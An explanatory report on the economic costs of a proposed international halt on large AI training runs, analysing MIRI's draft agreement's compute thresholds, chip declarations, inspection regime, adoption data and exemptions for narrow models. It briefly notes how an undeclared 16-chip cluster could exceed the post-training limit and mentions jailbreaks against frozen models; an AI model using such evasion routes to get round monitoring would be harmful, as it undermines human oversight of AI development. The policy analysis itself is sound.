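# The economic and social costs of halting large-scale AI training

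## What would a halt forbid, and what would it leave running?

Large-scale AI training is the computation that produces general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developers have made their systems more capable largely by making this computation bigger. A halt would legally ban training runs above a set size until governments decided to lift the ban. Its supporters want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before there is a reliable way to control it. Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a call for such a ban in late 2025. The costs of a halt would depend first on what it covered.

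The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states in keeping AI capabilities below a dangerous level. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse.

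### Training, post-training and inference

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. For a language model, the computer takes a passage of text, has the model predict the next word, compares the prediction with the real word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words. Developers call this first stage pre-training. In post-training, they train the model further on examples of good answers, human ratings or problems with checkable solutions, so that it follows instructions and reasons more reliably. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks, during which its parameters don't change.

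The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone who knows the hardware can calculate this by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the run's length in seconds. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, makes estimates this way or from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. When developers publish neither set of figures, it infers an estimate from the model's test scores, which is much rougher.

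### The limits in the draft agreement

The central rule in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). They would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can yet predict a model's abilities before training it, so they used the amount of computation, measured in FLOP, as a proxy. Many existing models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and some are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no treaty could recall them. The agreement instead bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to post-train any model that already exists when it takes effect.

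New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could go ahead under supervision. The developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission. The coalition's technical body could also grant exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

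The draft agreement also covers chips, because a ban on computation is hard to enforce without knowing where the computers are. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, the fast, low-precision format that Scher and colleagues assume. Sixteen of them, the largest cluster permitted without a declaration, do about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second at half their peak speed. That cluster would take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP, where supervision begins. It would take a hundred times as long, or two years, to reach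 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins.

Two years is probably an underestimate, because it assumes that the chips run at half of peak speed, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent for pre-training in its own cost calculations, which would extend the two years to roughly three to seven. Epoch AI also gives economic reasons to avoid any run longer than about nine months. The post-training limit on older models would be easier to break. On the draft's own assumptions, the owner of an undeclared 16-chip cluster could break the 10^23 FLOP limit on a downloaded model in about 73 days.

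The draft agreement also restricts some research, a step that Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea" but think unavoidable here. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same level of ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of a threefold reduction each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP at the start of a halt would need only 10^22 a little over four years later, and a permitted cluster could train it in a week without telling anyone. The agreement therefore restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose systems, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

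Scher and colleagues describe all of these numbers as best guesses, and the technical body could change them, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Any estimate of the costs therefore applies to one set of numbers, which the coalition could later raise or lower.

### Where the ceiling falls among existing models

Scher and colleagues put the 10^24 FLOP limit slightly below the scale of models "near the state of the art" in August 2025. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The limit is much further below the scale of the largest American models. The estimates below come from two Epoch AI compilations.

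| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is labelled "speculative", which in Epoch AI's main database means the true value could be thirty times higher or lower. Even at the low end of that range, the model used five times what the draft agreement would allow.

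Grok 4, from July 2025, still had the largest training run of known size in Epoch AI's findings as of September 2026, but the leading developers rarely publish these numbers any more. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the flagship models of 2026 may well have reached 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit. Growth is not perfectly steady. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, counting only the final run and not the experiments before it.

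Existing hardware could also exceed the limit quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that rate, a single run using the whole data centre would pass 10^24 FLOP in under two hours.

If the threefold yearly gain in efficiency has held since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a developer could now match that model with under 5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the halt's ceiling. The halt would allow new general-purpose models of moderate ability but rule out successors to the best ones.

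### What could go on running

The draft agreement lets data centres continue running existing AI services, under monitoring, and lets their owners keep the buildings and chips. Users could keep finding better ways to prompt existing models, since prompting does not change a model's parameters. Factories could continue making AI chips, although the coalition might cap their yearly output.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sketches a stricter design in which production of new AI chips stops but existing chips can still run existing AIs. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so AI services would continue, but the supply would shrink as the chips wore out.

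The draft lets owners keep running models, but they must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot confirm are doing only permitted work. Current methods for telling inference from training are immature, and the draft relies at first on inspectors with continuous physical access.

Scher and colleagues left inference mostly unrestricted because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence merely by running. They warned that if a halt came only after developers had built AI able to automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference too, and more invasively. That situation is now closer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the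 next generation of AI. A halt that began now might need to restrict some uses of the strongest existing models, which would make it cost more than the 2025 text implies.

### Halt, pause and pacing

The best-known earlier proposal was much milder. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Models up to GPT-4's level would not have been affected. The pause was meant to be voluntary, with a government moratorium as the fallback, but the large developers went on training.

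Unlike that pause, the draft agreement would legally bind states and has no end date. The coalition would hold a review conference every three years, and a state could leave on twelve months' notice, but only by giving up its large chip clusters or making them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might end once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend) and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They think this could take decades, and that a stop of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

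Pacing, which Amodei proposed in September 2026, would slow the improvement of AI, but he writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps: evaluators embedded inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first. Because pacing would delay large training runs and the draft agreement would cancel them, a cost estimate for one is of little use for the other.

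### How to count the costs

The cost of a halt is the difference between a future with it and a future without it, which economists call the baseline. Nobody can observe the baseline, and the choice of one can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes three scenarios for 2030. If recent trends continue, the hardware for the largest training run costs $200 billion, and there are 235 notable models above 10^26 FLOP. If AI falls short of expectations and investment levels off, the figures are $30 billion and 61 models. If investors come to expect widespread automation, they are about $1 trillion and 528 models. The same ban costs little in the second scenario, where much of the growth would never have happened, and a great deal in the third. A baseline should also include any restraint that would have happened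 without a halt. If companies adopt pacing, a halt gives up only the progress that would have happened under pacing.

In that comparison, the loss from any one resource is its opportunity cost, which is the value of the best use given up minus the value of the use that replaces it. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data centre. Training there would have produced $3 billion of value next year, but under a halt the company uses it to answer customers' requests, which produces $2 billion. The opportunity cost of the halt for that year is $1 billion. The $10 billion is not counted because the company has spent it either way.

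Some losses are transfers. If a developer can no longer offer a better model and its customers take $1 billion of business to a rival, the developer loses $1 billion in sales, but society as a whole loses much less, perhaps nothing. Similarly, when a government pays owners for chips it has taken, the money moves from taxpayers to owners, and society's loss comes from moving and guarding the chips and leaving them idle. Whether a transfer cancels out depends on whose costs are being added up. An American loss matched by a Chinese gain still counts as a loss in a total for the United States, but it cancels out in a total for the world.

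Costs also differ in how often they are paid. The draft agreement gives states 120 days to bring their chip clusters into declared facilities. They would pay for most of that once, but they would pay inspectors every year. To add the two together, economists convert the yearly cost into a present value, which discounts later payments. For a cost of *c* a year over *T* years at a discount rate *r*, the present value is *c* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*) / *r*. At 3 percent, $1 billion a year for twenty years is worth about $15 billion today. If the payments never end, the formula reduces to *c*/*r*, or about $33 billion, so under a treaty of unlimited duration a modest yearly cost can outweigh a large initial one.

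Benefits that arrive late should be counted separately from benefits that never arrive. If a halt delayed a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year by five years, 50,000 people would die whom it could have saved. That toll would stop growing once the treatment appeared, but if the treatment never came, it would keep rising by 10,000 every year. How much lost time could be made up after a halt depends on what research continued during it. If the halt banned only large training runs, developers could use several years of improvements in algorithms to catch up quickly. The draft agreement also restricts research on algorithms, so developers would resume from close to where they had stopped.

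## How much of AI's value depends on new large training runs?

Under a halt, people would keep existing AI models but lose the better ones that developers would have trained. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, Guthmann (2026) asked how large that loss would be per year. Guthmann imagined that anyone could download the strongest models of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that each team could use perhaps a hundredth of a model's original training compute per year to update it. Companies could still improve the software around the models, run their data centres more efficiently and reorganise their work. Guthmann asked how much this scenario would lower economic growth and the growth of AI capabilities over one year, five years or longer.

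Guthmann's scenario is close to what the draft agreement would bring about, except that the draft would let owners keep their models private and would limit updates to a fixed number of FLOP instead of a fraction of the original. Nobody can measure the loss directly, because no halt has happened, but surveys show how much of the existing models' ability firms now use.

### How far use trails ability

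Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share that said they had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023, when the bureau first asked, to about 10 percent by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. On the broader wording, it rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the official data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

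Since October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces the change to an executive order. The new name covers the same chatbots and forecasting tools as before, not the superintelligence that a halt is meant to prevent. The result hardly changed and was 25.0 percent by the start of November.

Large firms are more likely to use AI. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, an average of 40.7 percent used it across the six surveys up to early October, by Willison's calculation. AI use also varies widely by industry. In May 2026, about 40 percent of information-sector businesses used AI, compared with about 14 percent of retailers, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

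Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because they measure different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three of them at the end of 2025. About 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted some form of AI. All three figures can be true because most American firms are small but most American workers have large employers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI by September 2026. That figure comes from the spending records of Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers may not be representative of American businesses.

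How intensively people use AI is a better guide to the cost of a halt than how many have tried it. By Allen's figures, only 12 percent of workers used generative AI every day in November 2025. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. In 69 percent of their firms someone was actively using AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57 percent of the firms using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

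Anthropic has compared use with ability more directly. To measure ability, it used 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least double the speed of a task. By those ratings, models could speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations. Anthropic then checked which tasks people were giving to Claude at work, and its measure of use covered 33 percent of the tasks in those occupations.

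The 94 percent refers to what models from early 2023 could supposedly do. Three years later, the occupations that use AI most were still far from using all of those abilities. Part of the gap comes from the method, because Anthropic gave a task half weight when a person worked alongside Claude instead of handing the task over, and it could not see the use of other companies' models.

### Why the gap exists

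OpenAI calls the gap between what AI can do and what typical users do with it a "capability overhang", and reports that the gap widens as models improve. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the most advanced users draw on seven times as much of the models' intelligence as the average user, according to Fortune (2026). In Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blamed the way people use the tools, describing workers who give AI tasks that are far too small, such as looking something up, or far too big.

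If that diagnosis is right, a halt would cost relatively little for some years, because firms could keep learning to use the models they have. But OpenAI sells these models, so it has a reason to prefer that diagnosis. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that "you don't have clear product-market fit". In his view, people use chatbots lightly because chatbots are not yet useful enough to them. Better products might fix that without new training, but if better models are needed, light use today would be a reason to expect a larger loss from a halt.

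Each explanation probably holds for some tasks. Anthropic's list of reasons for the gap includes limits of the models, but also legal constraints, software that the models can't yet connect to, and the need for a person to check the work. Its example is authorising a prescription refill, which a language model could speed up in principle but which Anthropic had never observed Claude doing. Legal constraints would still apply to a new model, and a hospital could connect an existing model to its pharmacy system during a halt.

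### Getting more from the same model

Much of what people call AI progress happens outside the model. Some of it comes from agent harnesses, software that breaks a large project into steps small enough for a model to handle. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* gives Codex and Claude Code as examples. Better harnesses, like better prompting, would stay legal under the draft agreement.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that the way people use a model can greatly affect what it accomplishes, even without a new training run. When software sends Claude a single request, the success rate falls to 50 percent at tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours, The Decoder reports. In conversations on Claude's website, where users can notice mistakes and ask for corrections, Anthropic estimates that the rate would not fall to 50 percent until tasks reached about 19 hours, more than five times as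 long. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because people choose which tasks to bring to a conversation and may give up early on hopeless ones, but so large a difference is hard to explain by selection alone.

In a separate study, Anthropic estimated that US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percent a year if the whole economy adopted the models then available over ten years and those models never improved. Over the decade, that compounds to about 20 percent more output per hour of work. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. The average was 1.4 hours, and Claude's estimates implied that AI had cut the time by about 80 percent. Anthropic weighted each saving by the task's share of the national wage bill and assumed no saving on tasks missing from the sample.

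This is the closest thing available to an estimate for Guthmann's scenario, and it is probably too high. Claude supplied the time estimates for its own work, and the study left out the time users spend checking and correcting the results. Controlled trials have usually found smaller savings. Anthropic cites results of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and some trials in which AI slowed people down. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's estimate fell by about half once the company counted the tasks that Claude fails. That would leave output per hour roughly 9 percent higher after ten years. Stanford HAI (2026) describes productivity gains as measurable within narrow tasks but calls the national evidence "early and mixed".

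Even so, the lower figure is a substantial gain from models that already existed. A halt would not necessarily preserve all of it. Scher and colleagues worry that new techniques for making much better use of inference could produce dangerous abilities without a large training run. If better harnesses did this, the coalition would have a reason to restrict them.

### What better models add

Customers move when a better product appears. In the St. Louis Fed figures, OpenAI's share of paying businesses rose through most of 2025 and then levelled off. Anthropic's growth accelerated sharply in early 2026, and by October more businesses were paying it than any other provider in the index. Because these data count providers rather than models, and one business can pay several providers, they don't show how many customers abandoned an old model. Developers also withdraw old models from sale, so some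 customers switch because they have to.

Fast switching is also a poor measure of how much users would lose without new models. Suppose a $20 monthly subscription gives each customer $30 worth of benefit, and a new model at the same price gives $33 worth. Every customer has a reason to switch, and the old model's revenue could fall to zero within weeks. But without the new model, each customer would have missed out on only $3 of benefit a month.

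The larger losses would be in tasks that no existing model does reliably. When software sent Claude a single request, Claude succeeded only about 60 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45 percent of the time on tasks of more than five hours. A firm that has to find and redo the failures may save no time. An improvement from 45 to 90 percent could turn a tool that isn't worth using into one that replaces days of work, and its value would rise by much more than its success rate.

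Past progress in AI depended on new large training runs. Scher and colleagues note that in five years AI went from being unable to hold a conversation to answering hard exam questions and, by some companies' accounts, writing a substantial fraction of their code. No amount of prompting would have enabled a model from 2020 to do these things. If a halt had begun then, people would have missed out on nearly all of the value they now get from chatbots.

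Older models are good enough for some jobs. Willison used GPT-5 to chart the Census Bureau's AI figures in September 2025 and GPT-6 Astra to update the chart in November 2026. Someone who mainly needs charts like these would lose little if GPT-5 were the last model trained. The share of AI's value that depends on new training varies widely between users, and is presumably highest for those doing research or long software projects.

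### How a frozen model ages

An existing model would also lose some of its value over time. Its training data ends at a fixed date, so it leaves out later laws, software versions and medical guidelines. Developers can partly work around this by having the model search the web or by putting recent documents into its prompt. But the model then has to process the new material again for every request, which takes more computation, and the approach works less well when a subject has changed throughout.

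A model's security also gets worse with age. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer tried to prevent. Scher and colleagues describe even frontier models as easy to jailbreak. Developers can block some attacks by filtering requests and answers, but other flaws come from the model's own behaviour and need further training to fix.

The draft agreement still allows retraining up to its post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP per run. This limit is more restrictive for some models than for others. The table compares it with Guthmann's assumption that each team could use 1% of a model's original training compute per year.

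| Model | Original training compute (FLOP) | The 10^23 limit as a share of the original | One hundredth of the original (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3% | 3 × 10^22 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 2% | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.48% | 2.1 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.26% | 3.8 × 10^23 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 0.02% | 5 × 10^24 |
| A model at 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 | 0.01% | 10^25 |

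For the smaller open-weight models, the draft agreement allows more training compute than Guthmann assumes. But for a 2026 flagship model, which may have taken 10^27 FLOP to train, Guthmann's yearly allowance is a hundred times larger than one run at the draft agreement's limit. An estimate made for Guthmann's scenario would therefore understate how much users of the strongest models would lose under the draft agreement.

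A small fraction of a model's original training computation can be enough to train it on a lot of new text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) for each parameter and each token (a word or fragment of a word). Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so each token takes about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP, and 10^23 FLOP would cover about 41 billion tokens. That is roughly 30 billion words, or 300,000 books of 100,000 words each. The original training covered about 15.6 trillion tokens. Within that limit of 10^23 FLOP, a developer could teach the model several years of news and technical documentation, although the same computation would cover fewer tokens for a larger model.

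Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and training strengthens the approaches that worked. Generating those attempts takes a lot of computation on top of the training itself. Scher and colleagues chose the limit to prevent large modifications to old models, so if it works as they intend, owners could keep a model up to date but could not make it much more capable.

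Repairing models could also be slow. A run below 10^22 FLOP (about 4 billion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B) needs no permission and would probably be enough to fix most individual flaws. For a larger run, the developer would have to wait for the inspectors' approval, which might be tolerable for a yearly update but awkward when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. An emergency exemption for security repairs would be easy to add to the draft.

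### A formula for the yearly loss

A rough estimate of the loss needs only two numbers:

*yearly loss = V × s*

Here *V* is the value that AI would have added in that year without a halt, and *s* is the share of that value that requires training the halt forbids. The share should include the value that existing models lose as they age, if only a forbidden run could restore it. It should exclude anything that a harness, a permitted update or a new model below 10^24 FLOP could provide.

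Suppose that AI would have added $300 billion to the US economy in a given year, about 1 percent of national output.

| Share that needs forbidden training (*s*) | Lost in that year | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $75 billion | $225 billion |
| 50% | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| 80% | $240 billion | $60 billion |

No study has measured *s*. For the first year of a halt, 25 percent or less is plausible because AI spreads slowly through firms, and most of that year's new value would have come from more people using existing models. The share would then grow because each further year of the halt would prevent more new models, so Guthmann was right to ask about one year and five years separately. With *V* fixed at $300 billion, the five-year loss would be about $790 billion if the share rose steadily from 25 percent in the first year to 80 percent in the fifth, compared with $375 billion if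 it stayed at 25 percent.

*V* and *s* are also linked. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists the speed of AI progress and the pace of its spread through the economy as separate reasons why forecasts of AI's effect on jobs disagree. Faster spread raises *V* but can lower *s*, because it draws more value from existing models. Faster progress raises both. In the modest scenario of Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, which existing models might supply alone. In their extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and most of that would have to come from models nobody has trained yet. Someone who expects rapid progress should therefore not pair a large *V* with a small *s*. If *V* is $300 billion and *s* is 25 percent, the loss is $75 billion a year. If *V* is $3 trillion and *s* is 80 percent, the loss is $2.4 trillion a year, or 32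 times as much.

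## Which narrow AI systems could still be built?

A halt would remove less of AI's value if it exempted narrow systems. A program that forecasts rainfall or looks for disease in an eye scan does not obviously bring superintelligence closer. If developers could keep improving such systems, patients and drivers would lose less. How much less depends mostly on how large these systems are and whether anyone can separate them from general-purpose AI.

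### The exemptions in the draft agreement

Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft lets the coalition's technical body grant exemptions for specific kinds of training. These can cover safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that the body's director-general deems safe. An exemption can create a presumption of approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and can allow larger runs under the technical body's oversight. The United States and China can each veto any exemption.

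Article VIII, which restricts AI research, makes an exception for specific applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling, medical diagnostics, materials science and "robotics for specific tasks". A division of the technical body would decide whether a project avoids general abilities, and could later reverse its decision.

Neither article entitles developers to an exemption or provides a test for telling a narrow system from a general one. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it could cover spellcheckers and image recognition, but such systems usually take so little computation that they would need no permission anyway.

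### Where real systems fall

Developers of narrow systems often publish how many chips they used and for how long, which is enough for a rough estimate of training compute. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the three-dimensional structures that proteins form with DNA, RNA and drug molecules, has an open counterpart, OpenFold3-preview 2. *STORM* (2026), a paper on predicting how tightly drugs bind to proteins, reports that the developers of OpenFold3-preview 2 used 256 H100 chips for 14 days, or 86,016 chip-hours. The draft agreement rates an H100 at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, the run would have taken 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. At the 15 to 35 percent of full speed that Epoch AI assumes for pre-training, it took between about 5 × 10^22 and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

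*Large Language Models in Bioinformatics* (2025) lists the hardware used for several models, and the same method works for two of them. The Nucleotide Transformer, which analyses DNA, took about 28 days to train on 128 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. The protein model xTrimoPGLM took about 150 days on 96 servers with eight A100s each.

The largest biology models are bigger still. ESM3 generates new proteins from a partial description of their sequence, structure or function. Biohub's *ESM3* puts the training of its 98-billion-parameter version at over 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), according to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for Evo 2's training. That agrees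 with Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, which puts it at about twice ESM3's training compute.

Outside biology, well-known narrow models have needed much less:

- Google DeepMind trained GenCast, a weather model, in about five days on 32 of Google's own TPU chips.
- The developers of RETFound, which detects disease from images of the retina, used eight A100s for two weeks.
- Wayve's GAIA-1, which generates driving video for developing self-driving cars, took 15 days on 64 A100s.
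- OpenVLA, which controls robot arms from written instructions, took 14 days on the same number.

| System | Task | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | Retinal images | 0.5–1 × 10^21 | No permission |
| GenCast | Weather | 1–2 × 10^21 | No permission |
| OpenVLA | Robot arms | 4–8 × 10^21 | No permission, but close to the line |
| GAIA-1 | Driving video | 4–9 × 10^21 | No permission, but close to the line |
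| Nucleotide Transformer | DNA | 1.4–3.4 × 10^22 | Approval |
| OpenFold3-preview 2 | Protein structures | 0.5–1.1 × 10^23 | Approval |
| xTrimoPGLM | Proteins | 0.5–1.1 × 10^24 | Approval, or an exemption at the top of the range |
| ESM3 (98 billion parameters) | Protein design | 1.07 × 10^24 | Exemption |
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | Genomes | 2.2 × 10^24 | Exemption |

The driving and robotics figures are from 2023 and 2024, and companies with commercial fleets rarely publish the size of their training runs. A driving company's main model in 2026 could easily need approval and perhaps an exemption. That may be why Article IV mentions self-driving vehicles by name.

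Most narrow systems are much smaller than the ones at the bottom of the table. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 biology models, nearly all released since September 2024. Most had between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Only a small subset had estimates of training compute, which ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. A halt would therefore leave nearly all biology models legal, and a large share of them unsupervised.

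The largest specialised protein models could reach the 10^24 ceiling during a long halt. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the computation used for such models, which include AlphaFold, had recently grown about 2.2-fold a year. Starting from OpenFold3-preview 2, it would reach the ceiling in about three years at that rate, though the statistical uncertainty is large enough that it could take one year or more than twenty.

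Models can also improve without getting larger. Epoch AI thinks that the amount and quality of data limit biological AI more than computation does. EvolutionaryScale, the company that developed ESM3, later released a family of protein models with at most 6 billion parameters, and its *ESM Cambrian* reports that they match or beat much larger earlier ones. Throughout a halt, a laboratory could also get better predictions from an existing model without any further training. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* describes running the model many times on the same problem and keeping the prediction with the highest confidence score. For antibodies binding to their targets, the results were still improving at 1,000 runs.

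Some abilities, however, do seem to need scale. Biohub reports that larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems, such as building a protein around atoms in specified positions. A halt without exemptions would cap such progress slightly below the level of an existing model.

### Narrow products built on general models

The table understates the problem, because many products that do one job are built on a general-purpose model. OpenVLA, which controls robot arms, builds on Meta's Llama 2 language model, and EMMA, Waymo's research model for driving, builds on Google's Gemini. During a halt, developers could adapt existing general models to new tasks within the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, but nobody would supply better models to adapt.

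Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a clear example of a narrow system that could still be built. The software has general-purpose language models propose possible illnesses, choose the next question or test, and challenge one another's conclusions. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83 percent of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36 percent for physicians who had reference materials.

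During a halt, Microsoft could keep running MAI-DxO on existing models, improve its instructions, connect it to hospital records and find out whether it works as well with real patients. It would lose the gains from replacing the underlying model with a better one. Microsoft could ask to train its own medical model under the exemption for medical technology, but a model that can question a patient, read a specialist's notes and reason about rare diseases needs broad language skills and a great deal of general knowledge. Inspectors would have trouble explaining how it differed from the models the agreement bans.

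In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. A separate program checks each proof, so a proof that is valid today would remain valid during a halt. When programmers changed a library, an existing Claude model could write a new proof, and engineers could extend the work to many libraries that have no proofs. But programs too complex for the existing models would have to wait for better software around those models, or for people to verify them by hand, which took 20 person-years for one operating system kernel.

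An exemption for automated verification is harder to justify than one for medicine. Although the proofs have a narrow purpose, they depend on a general skill at writing and reasoning about code. A model that improves at this also gets better at AI research, the ability that Scher and colleagues most want to stop from growing. A halt would therefore preserve current automated verification but probably rule out a better model for it, even though more secure software would benefit nearly everyone.

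Researchers depend on general models too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 17 percent of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledged using specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Researchers may have used the language model for anything from polishing a paragraph to planning an experiment, so the similar rates don't mean the tools are equally valuable. Still, an exemption for biology models would probably protect only part of what AI contributes to biology.

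EU law already distinguishes general-purpose models from narrower ones, partly by whether they work with human language. Under European Commission guidelines, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The guidelines list chess and weather models as examples that fall outside this category. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, conclude that ESM3 falls outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models because it does not work in human language. By contrast, the draft agreement covers every training run above its thresholds by default, so a new model the size of ESM3 would be illegal until the technical body exempted it.

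### What permission would cost

For developers of the systems in the middle of the table, the burden of a halt would be getting approval. The developer must disclose its code and data, and the technical body's staff can refuse the run solely because they think they have not seen enough of the data. The American and Chinese inspectors can each withhold approval or demand changes, and Article IV gives them no deadline.

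Supervision continues after the run starts. The technical body approves a set of small changes in advance, and the developer must report any it makes and hand over copies of the partly trained and final model on request. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities, the body can pause the run or a whole class of runs, so a problem with one company's protein model might stop work at its competitors.

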